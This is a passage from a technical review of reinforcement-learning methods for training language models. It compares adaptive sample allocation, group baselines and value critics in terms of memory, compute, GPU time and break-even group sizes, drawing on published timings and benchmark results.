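HORA's criterion is odd for solved prompts. After eight correct answers, it assigns the next sample a value of 0.9 because that sample will probably be correct too, but only a wrong answer would make the rewards differ. Solved prompts received 12% of the extra samples.

Wang and colleagues report pass@n, the chance that at least one of n answers is correct. With an average of 32 samples per prompt, HORA beat GRPO at the largest n (256 or 1,024) in 10 of 12 comparisons across three sizes of Qwen2.5 and four benchmarks. HORA's single-answer accuracy was similar to GRPO's for the two smaller models and up to four points higher for the largest. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, HORA mainly improves coverage. The differences on AIME are only a few problems. For example, the 7-billion-parameter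 model's pass@1024 on AIME 2025 rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

In a comparison of allocation rules inside the same training program, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with HORA solved 21 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. It solved 19 with equal groups and 18 with VIP's rule. With a rule that gave all the extra samples to prompts with no correct answer, it solved 17 and had lower single-answer accuracy than with HORA on all four benchmarks. When the average was 16 samples per prompt, it solved 18 with either HORA or equal groups. Eight of those samples are drawn initially, which leaves few to reallocate.

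Pilot-Commit draws trial groups for three times as many prompts as it will train on. With K = 64, it samples 16 answers per prompt in the trial and 48 more for each selected prompt. It leaves prompts outside the range for a later pass through the data, but permanently removes those with only correct trial answers from the training set. The trial for one update runs alongside the final sampling for the previous one, so some answers come from a slightly older policy.

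The table shows how many millions of samples each method needed to reach the target accuracy, averaged over seven mathematics tests. All runs trained on 128 prompts per update.

| Model | K | Target accuracy | GRPO | Pilot-Commit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 128 | 44.0% | 15.97 | 10.57 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 41.3% | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 47.3% | 2.50 | 1.66 | 1.5 |
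| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 45.0% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 47.3% | 1.56 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 47.1% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64 | 57.0% | 4.10 | 2.15 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 54.3% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.0 |

The largest saving, 1.9 times, needs some caution because GRPO first reached 57.0% at the end of its 500 updates, and once accuracy levels off, a small difference in score becomes a large difference in samples. The other savings with large groups are more consistent. They probably come from skipping very hard prompts and removing solved ones, since final accuracy was about the same with an upper limit of 0.625 on the trial pass rate as with no upper limit.

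AdaRoll-GRPO checks the results after every answer, updating its estimate of that prompt's pass rate and choosing which prompt in the batch to sample next. By default, it tries to maximize the smallest reward variance in the batch, so it keeps sampling prompts whose answers have all received the same reward. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues compute the best decision for every possible set of results before training and store the decisions in a table. Four prompts sharing 16 samples have about 735,000 possible sets of results, but eight prompts sharing 64 have about 27 quadrillion. An exact table is therefore practical only for a handful of prompts at a time.

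With the same number of samples, AdaRoll-GRPO improved on GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 4.2 points. The gains were larger on datasets with more varied difficulty, as one would expect if allocation caused them. The researchers also tried other goals, including maximising the number of prompts with at least one correct answer, which is close to HORA's goal. That gave accuracy 1.3 points lower on average than the default.

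### Whether large groups help mainly by avoiding uniform ones

In Cheng and colleagues' PPO experiments, larger groups did better on hard problems even with a critic, which can learn from answers that all got the same reward. If uniform groups were the main problem with small K, the critic should have removed most of the benefit of larger groups.

Kim and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. Discarding or skipping uniform groups should help most when K is small, since that is when they are most common. Pilot-Commit saved least at K = 16, but this isn't a clean test, partly because the trial used half of each group at K = 16 and only a quarter at K = 64 or 128. In another experiment, with 12,288 samples per update, Kim and colleagues varied the number of answers per selected prompt from about 40 to 80 and used the rest for trials, and final accuracy hardly changed. Very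 large groups may therefore have little benefit once a trainer has screened its prompts.

The GRPO runs in the table show how many more samples larger groups use without screening. On the 8-billion-parameter model, K = 16 reached 47.1% with 0.63 million samples, while K = 64 needed 1.56 million to reach 47.3%. K = 64 produced fewer uniform groups but was not more efficient per sample. On the 14-billion-parameter model, K = 16 peaked at 54.3%, which was the target score, while K = 64 went on to reach 57.0% with about eight times as many samples. Because the number of prompts per update was fixed, the batch grew with K, so this comparison can't separate the effect of group size from that of batch size.

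Deng and colleagues removed uniform groups without changing K. They trained robot policies with eight attempts per scene and added a small bonus for careful execution, such as not hitting other objects. The bonus breaks ties between attempts with the same outcome, but every success still scores higher than every failure. On four simulated tasks, the policies reached target success rates with up to 56% fewer attempts. The bonus also gives the policy new information about how to do the task, so the reduction isn't due only to having fewer uniform groups. A mathematics checker that marks only the final answer provides no such bonus.

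Adaptive allocation may also help by changing how much each prompt counts in the update. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, moving samples between difficulty classes raised pass@8 by about 10% relative to GRPO, at an average of four samples per prompt. A second method in the paper doesn't change the number of samples and instead gives more weight to classes with higher loss. It raised pass@8 by 10.6%, even though reweighting can't create differences in reward within a group whose samples all got the same one.

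## When generating the samples costs more than training the value network

Counting samples treats every answer as taking the same time to produce and leaves out the resources needed to run a critic. A developer has a fixed number of processors and wants the best model after a given number of hours. A critic takes up memory with a second network and adds computation to every answer, while a group baseline uses up one of every K samples. Which is more efficient depends mainly on how long it takes to generate and score an answer.

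### Memory for a second network

Training with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages. A frozen network takes only 2 bytes per parameter. The table applies these figures to networks of 7 billion parameters and leaves out activations, the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

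| Network | Bytes per parameter | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 |
| Critic | 16 | 112 |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 |

Removing the critic lowers the total from 252 gigabytes to 140, a saving of 44%. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, the policy and the critic are the only models in memory, so removing the critic saves half. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, also reports a saving of close to half. It assumes the trainer was generating the extra attempts per prompt anyway, but a trainer with a critic could spread the same attempts over more prompts.

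The memory saving matters most on small machines. Sharding splits the critic's training state across processors, so each processor holds 14 gigabytes of it when there are eight and less than 2 when there are 64. A trainer can also offload the critic to the host computer's memory while the policy generates. At 25 gigabytes per second, moving 14 gigabytes per processor takes just over half a second each way, which is negligible in a step that lasts minutes.

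Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters. If the adapters have 1% as many parameters as the network, a 7-billion-parameter critic needs about 15 gigabytes. If it shares its frozen weights with the policy, it needs only about 1 gigabyte more than the policy does. Every token still passes through the whole network, so adapters save much more memory than time.

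*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that using smaller critics lowers peak memory by 20% and shortens each step by about 20 seconds. A single small critic gave worse results than a full-sized one, so the method trains two and ignores advantages at points where the two critics strongly agree.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026) instead gives a small critic information that the policy doesn't see. On two base models, the small critics had explained variances of 0.655 and 0.632, while ordinary critics as large as the policy had 0.446 and 0.564. The policies trained with the small critics had higher overall accuracy than the strongest baseline. However, better predictions don't always produce a better policy. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, showing a full-sized critic the reference answer and a solution raised its explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97, but validation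 accuracy changed by less than a point.

Removing the critic can also speed up generation by freeing memory for more answers at once. While writing an answer, the policy stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the key-value cache. This takes about 60 kilobytes per token for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so a 4,000-token answer needs about 240 megabytes. If removing the critic frees 14 gigabytes, the policy can generate about 58 more answers at once. Generation doesn't speed up this way if the trainer already offloads the critic during generation.

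### Operations per token

A forward pass through a network with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training on a token takes about 6P in total.

| Step | Policy and reference model | Equal-sized critic |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the token | 2P | none |
| Recomputing its probability before the update | 2P | none |
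| Computing its probability under the reference model | 2P | none |
| Predicting the value | none | 2P |
| Training | 6P | 6P |
| Total | 12P | 8P |

By this count, a critic adds two thirds to the computation for each answer. The ratio changes with the training method. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* uses no KL penalty and takes the token probabilities from the generation software, which leaves 8P for the policy, the same as for the critic. Hou and colleagues updated the critic twice for each policy update, which raises the critic's computation to 14P. A reward model as large as the policy adds 2P to every answer, with or without a critic.

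### The break-even group size

Let a be the cost of one answer without a critic, including the policy training on it, and let c be the extra cost of running and training the critic on that answer. By the K − 1 rule, K answers with a group baseline have about as much within-prompt noise as K − 1 answers with an exact prompt-level critic. The group costs Ka per prompt and the critic's answers cost (K − 1)(a + c), so the group is cheaper when

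$$Ka<(K-1)(a+c)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{c}{a}>\frac{1}{K-1}$$

At c/a = 8/12, this holds from K = 3. If the critic adds only 10% to the compute per answer, it holds only above K = 11. Larger groups do better in this comparison because a group loses the equivalent of one answer per prompt regardless of its size, while the critic adds compute to every answer.

Real critics make errors. Suppose the critic's mean squared error on a prompt is ε times the reward variance. Its advantages then have 1 + ε times the variance they would have with an exact baseline, and it needs 1 + ε times as many answers. The condition becomes

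$$(1+\varepsilon)\Big(1+\frac ca\Big)>\frac{K}{K-1}$$

The table gives the smallest group that takes less compute than the critic. At a pass rate of 0.5, the typical error is 0.16 for ε = 0.1 and 0.25 for ε = 0.25.

| c/a | Exact critic | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

When the critic takes little compute to train, its accuracy matters more than the compute it uses. When c/a is 0.05, a critic error of 0.16 lowers the break-even group size from 22 samples to 8.

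This rule is a derivation from the K − 1 rule, not a published result, and it depends on the same approximations. It also holds the number of prompts fixed, so the critic draws K − 1 answers to each. A trainer with a critic would do better to draw one answer to each of many prompts, which also reduces between-prompt noise. With the earlier formulas for a fixed number of answers, the best group size gives a total noise proportional to (√V_w + √V_b)², where V_w is the within-prompt noise and V_b the between-prompt noise. An exact critic with one answer per prompt gives V_w + V_b. The best group is then cheaper only when

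$$\frac ca>\frac{2\sqrt{V_wV_b}}{V_w+V_b}$$

In the earlier example, where V_w is 49 times V_b, the threshold is 0.28. An equal-sized critic, at 8/12, is worth using only while V_w is below about 7 times V_b, but a critic that adds only 10% is worth using until V_w reaches about 400 times V_b.

In both rules, the critic supplies only one number per prompt. If it also halved the within-prompt noise by separating good steps from bad ones, replacing it with group sampling would use less compute in the fixed-prompt comparison only if c exceeded a, whatever the group size.

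### Why hours differ from operation counts

To generate one token, a processor has to read all of the policy's weights from memory. A 3-billion-parameter model with 2-byte weights takes up 6 gigabytes, which an A100 reads in about 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.02 milliseconds. If the processor works on many answers at once, it can use each read of the weights for all of them, so in principle about 150 answers take little more time than one.

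*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a Qwen2.5 model of that size. Going from 8 answers at a time to 512 cut the generation time per token by a factor of 21, compared with the factor of 64 that perfect sharing would have given. Larger batches brought no further gain.

Even with batching, each token has to wait for the one before it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that an answer of T tokens needs T generation steps in sequence, but a critic can score all T tokens in one pass. The critic's 8P operations therefore usually take less time than the operation count suggests. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that puts generation at 70–80% of total time. If generation takes 75% and the other 10P operations take the remaining 25%, a critic adds about 20% to the total.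 A group then has to be larger than 6 to take less time than an exact prompt-level critic.

Answers to the same prompt can also share computation, since the policy processes the prompt once and reuses the cached result for the whole group. This saves little on a 300-token mathematics problem with 4,000-token answers. But if an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and writes 4,000 of its own, sharing the prompt among eight answers reduces the tokens processed per answer from 24,000 to 6,500 during generation. A trainer that draws one answer per prompt doesn't get this saving. Generation time falls less than the token count because the policy processes prompt tokens in parallel.

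If generation and training run at the same time on separate processors, the slower one determines the step time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives typical times for one PPO step with a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 processors. Generation takes 30–45 seconds, reward scoring 5–8, computing reference probabilities 4–6, and four passes of training 8–12. Overlapping these stages cuts the step from 50–75 seconds to 35–50. A critic may not lengthen the step as long as generation is slower than training, but it still occupies processors that could generate more answers.

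### Estimates from published timings

Papers seldom report c/a, but several report enough to estimate it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) used four L40S GPUs. Generating and checking 32 attempted proofs for each of 16 theorems took about 120 seconds, and one pass of policy training took about 70. A critic of the same size would add about 70 seconds for training and a third of that for value predictions, which brings the total from 190 seconds to about 283.

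*To Critic Or Not To Critic* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to complete tasks in a computer terminal. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO used an estimated 18–29% less processor time than two versions of PPO. The GRPO estimate excludes training on uniform groups, which the trainer skipped.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. The 500 updates took 98.1 GPU-days on 32 GPUs, or about 530 seconds per update. In a modified version of the run, computing token probabilities twice took 20 seconds, so a forward pass takes roughly 10 seconds and a critic's 8P operations would take about 40. This estimate is crude because the timed passes covered unfinished answers instead of the training batch.

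The training times that Brantley and colleagues reported give two more estimates, if PPO drew one answer per prompt where GRPO drew two.

| Setting | Estimated c/a | Smallest K cheaper than an exact critic |
|---|---|---|
| Brantley and colleagues, 7B, mathematics | 1.03 | 2 |
| Operation count, equal-sized critic | 0.67 | 3 |
| *Rewarding the Unlikely*, proofs | 0.49 | 4 |
| Brantley and colleagues, 1.5B, mathematics | 0.44 | 4 |
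| *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, terminal tasks | 0.22–0.41 | 4–6 |
| Yao and colleagues, 8B, long answers | 0.08 | 15 |

The estimates vary by a factor of more than ten, so no single break-even group size applies to all runs. The critic seems to add the least relative overhead with the longest answers, where generation takes up most of the time. The high estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model probably reflects a lack of memory as well as extra operations, since PPO's memory use there peaked at 93% of capacity.

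### Waiting for the longest answers

Some answers are much longer than others. If one answer in twenty is unusually slow, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one slow answer, and 96% of groups of 64 do. Whether grouping slows training depends on how the trainer schedules its work. In synchronous training, every processor waits for the slowest answer in the whole batch before an update, so the expected wait for a batch of 1,024 answers is about the same whether it contains 128 groups of eight or 1,024 single answers.

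Group size matters more in asynchronous training, where the trainer uses answers as they arrive, because one slow answer delays the rest of its group. SPO's simulated 4.35-fold gain depended on these delays and on discarding slow attempts. In real training, Bai and colleagues found that their LiSAO runs, which used a critic and one answer per prompt, took only 10–13% less time than GRPO for the same number of answers. The critic's extra computation evidently didn't cancel out the time saved elsewhere, although differences in answer length may also have contributed to the difference.

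Partial rollouts reduce the wait while still sampling a group of answers for each prompt. When a processor finishes a short answer, it immediately starts another. Once there are enough finished answers for an update, the trainer pauses the unfinished ones and resumes them after the update. But different versions of the policy then generate different parts of each resumed answer. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, ordinary partial rollouts cut training from 98.1 to 51.6 GPU-days but lowered average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 57.3% to 45.9%.

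Their method, RollVerify, checks each paused answer before resuming it:

1. After an update, the new policy computes the probability of every token in the unfinished answer.
2. For each token, the method divides this by the token's probability when it was generated and measures how far the ratio is from 1.
3. It goes through the segments that successive policies wrote and cuts the answer at the first segment whose average deviation is 0.01 or more.
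4. It then cuts what is left at the first token whose own deviation is 2 or more.
5. The new policy continues from the remaining text.

RollVerify kept 83% of the partially generated tokens and reached 57.2% accuracy in 57.5 GPU-days. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it matched ordinary GRPO's 62.5% accuracy and reduced training from 112 GPU-days to 65.1. The saving on the 8-billion-parameter model grew with the maximum answer length. If RollVerify keeps less than half of the tokens over a recent window, the trainer returns to waiting for complete answers.

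| Context limit (tokens) | GRPO, GPU-days | RollVerify, GPU-days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 1.1 |
| 16,000 | 51.8 | 37.1 | 1.4 |
| 32,000 | 98.1 | 57.5 | 1.7 |
| 64,000 | 261 | 137 | 1.9 |

Stragglers are partly a scheduling problem, and solving it means a critic adds relatively more time to each update. An update takes about 310 seconds with RollVerify, so a 40-second critic step would add 13% instead of 8%, and the break-even group size falls from 15 samples to 9. Yao and colleagues tested only systems in which generation and training take turns on the same processors, and they leave fully asynchronous training to later work.

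### Generating many answers and training on few

So far, *a* has included both generation and policy training, but a trainer doesn't have to train on every answer it generates. Xu and colleagues propose PODS, a method for machines that can generate far more answers at a time than they can train on. In their measurements on eight A100 processors, training ran out of memory above 32 answers per processor. The usual remedy is to split the batch into parts and add up their gradients, which makes each update slower.

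PODS generates n answers to a prompt, scores them all, and trains on the m answers whose rewards have the highest variance. Xu and colleagues prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-reward answers and some of the lowest, so the trainer can find it quickly by sorting. When rewards are 0 or 1, half of the subset comes from the answers with each reward. If there are too few answers with one reward, answers with the other fill the remaining places. PODS then computes GRPO's advantages within the subset.

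Under the operation count above, generating 64 answers and training on all of them takes 64 × 12P, or 768P, operations per token of answer length. Generating 64 but training on only 16 takes 64 × 2P + 16 × 10P, or 288P. An ordinary group of 16, with training on every answer, takes 192P.

Xu and colleagues tested PODS with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics and chemistry questions. In four settings that used adapters and a single processor, PODS usually generated 64 answers per prompt and trained on 16, while GRPO generated and trained on 8 or 16. In two settings with eight processors, both generated 512, but GRPO trained on all of them and PODS on 128. PODS reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast in every setting.

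With n = 64, performance held up until m fell to about 4. Performance improved as n rose to about 64 answers and got worse beyond 128, because generation slowed as memory filled up and the extra answers added little variety.

The choice of answers seems to matter, since maximum-variance selection did better than random selection, which on average gives the same update as an ordinary group of m. Cheng and colleagues likewise gained little from generating 256 answers and training on a random 64. But choosing by reward changes the training signal. At a pass rate of 0.1, a group of 64 contains about 6 correct answers. A maximum-variance subset of 16 keeps all 6 and adds 10 wrong ones, so the apparent pass rate rises to nearly 0.4 and the policy gets a larger update on hard prompts. Some of PODS's speedup may come from this reweighting. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the selection makes training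 off-policy, and that using more prompts with fewer answers each might bring similar gains.

PODS should also save less time when answers are longer than in its experiments, which limited the total length to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. If generation takes 75% of the step's time, training on a quarter of the answers removes three quarters of the remaining 25%, which shortens the step by only 19%.

Answers in uniform groups are the easiest to leave out because they contribute no gradient. *C-GRPO* (2026), which chooses group sizes from a calibration run, skipped these groups and spent 0.75 hours on forward and backward passes, compared with 1.65 hours for fixed groups of ten. It scored 57.2% on GSM8K in 3.8 GPU-hours. Fixed groups of 8, 32 and 128 scored 52.8%, 54.8% and 55.3%, and the groups of 128 took 44.5 GPU-hours. The paper cautions that its 4.1-point lead over groups of ten is about one run's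 standard error, so the time saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes CPPO, which drops answers with small advantages before the training pass and fills the freed capacity with more prompts. All three methods reduce the compute that large groups need by lowering *a*, and they work best when training is the bottleneck.

### Sandboxes and paid graders

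Agents raise a in ways that operation counts don't include. In the terminal experiments of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the model ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, where each turn took 2.6 seconds. An attempt averaged 26–30 turns, or about 70–80 seconds of sandbox time. In one GRPO run, the estimated GPU time was about 12 seconds per attempt, because each GPU served many attempts at once.

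The paper's cost estimates leave out the sandboxes' own computing time. If a second of sandbox time cost a tenth as much as a second of GPU time, including it would raise a by about 60%. For a critic with c/a = 0.3, the ratio would fall to about 0.19, and the smallest group cheaper than an exact critic would rise from 5 samples to 7.

Graders have a similar effect. *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training* (Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta, 2026) cites an estimate that running the reward model can take 20–40% of the compute in methods that draw several samples per prompt. Adding this to the 12P count lowers c/a from 0.67 to between 0.40 and 0.53, which raises the break-even group size from 3 samples to at most 4. A grader would have to use a much larger share of the compute to change the comparison.

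A paid outside model costs money but may not use much processor time. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) used such a model to critique about 16 of the 128 answers in each step. The step took 255 seconds, compared with 219 when a local model wrote about 18 critiques. According to the paper, the added time was spent waiting for the outside service and could overlap with generation. A developer who pays for each call would still include the price in *a*.

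The terminal experiments directly test whether a critic is worth using when generating attempts takes a lot of compute. GRPO drew 16 attempts per task and PPO drew one. Larger values of α mean that PPO relies less on the critic's predictions for unfinished attempts. The test score is the average over two terminal benchmarks, and the validation tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks.

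| Attempts per update | Method | Test score | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | GRPO | 29.1 | 52.7 |
| 128 | PPO, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 56.1 |
| 128 | PPO, α = 1.5 | 32.0 | 58.1 |
| 512 | GRPO | 32.9 | 61.5 |
| 512 | PPO, α = 0.5 | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 512 | PPO, α = 1.5 | 38.8 | 62.3 |
| 2,048 | GRPO | 38.9 | 70.8 |
| 2,048 | PPO, α = 0.5 | 39.1 | 69.7 |
| 2,048 | PPO, α = 1.5 | 38.5 | 69.5 |

On the test benchmarks, PPO with 128 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Training the critic beforehand took about 50 more, which still leaves PPO's total at less than half of GRPO's. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* concludes that critics are worthwhile only at small compute budgets, because GRPO matched PPO with less compute when both used 2,048 attempts. But PPO with 512 attempts and α = 1.5 also matched GRPO with 2,048 on the test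 benchmarks, so the critic may have reduced the number of attempts needed at the larger budget too.

Both of these savings came with lower validation scores. PPO with 128 attempts scored 5.4 points below GRPO with 512, and PPO with 512 attempts and α = 1.5 scored 8.5 points below GRPO with 2,048. Each setting had only one training run, so either comparison could be misleading.

A fourfold saving in attempts is also much more than a better prompt-level baseline can explain, since a group of 16 uses only about 6% of its samples for the baseline. One possible reason is token-level credit, which the critic's access to the hidden grading tests may have helped it assign. Another is the number of tasks per update. With 128 attempts, GRPO trained on 8 tasks and PPO on 128, so GRPO had much more between-prompt noise. Groups of four would have covered 32 tasks with the same number of attempts.

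### The missing comparison

A fair test would run a critic and a group method, both carefully tuned, on the same processors for the same number of hours, but no experiment described here does this. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* comes closest on compute, but it fixed the number of updates, estimated processor time afterwards, and used groups of 16 for all terminal runs. It also tuned the critic's learning rate and number of training passes but did not similarly tune the group size.

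Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, come closest on tuning. They started from a standard PPO setup and changed one component at a time, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% reward on such a set, so a failure points to the training procedure. Ordinary PPO collapsed. Five changes made training with a critic stable or improved it:

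- The clipping rule limits the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio.
- The critic's output stays within the range of possible rewards.
- The critic learns to predict the final reward, as in VC-PPO.
- The policy uses raw advantages without dividing them by their standard deviation over the batch. The division enlarges small errors when the policy is nearly perfect.
- The parameter λ depends on answer length, as in VAPO.

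Qi and colleagues then trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. Their critic, with one answer per prompt, outperformed both an ordinary critic and Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. On models of up to 30 billion parameters, it matched or exceeded the group method. All methods used the same clipping rule and the same number of answers per update, so this is a good test of the advantage estimates. But the critic's extra computation takes time that could have been spent generating more answers for the group method. Dr. GRPO also had only a sixteenth as many prompts per update, and a smaller group might have suited it better.

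The missing experiment would tune the group size, learning rate and number of prompts for the group method, and the critic's size, preparation and λ for PPO. Time spent preparing the critic would count toward PPO's time limit. The group method could use the freed memory for larger generation batches, and both methods would use partial rollouts and run with several random seeds. The experiment would include short mathematics answers and long agent tasks to cover both ends of the range of c/a.

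The test should also include the same critic with its predictions averaged over each prompt, so that it supplies only a baseline. Even a perfect prompt-level baseline can at most halve the number of samples needed with a well-chosen group size, so if the full critic saves more than that, the extra saving would have to come from assigning credit within answers.
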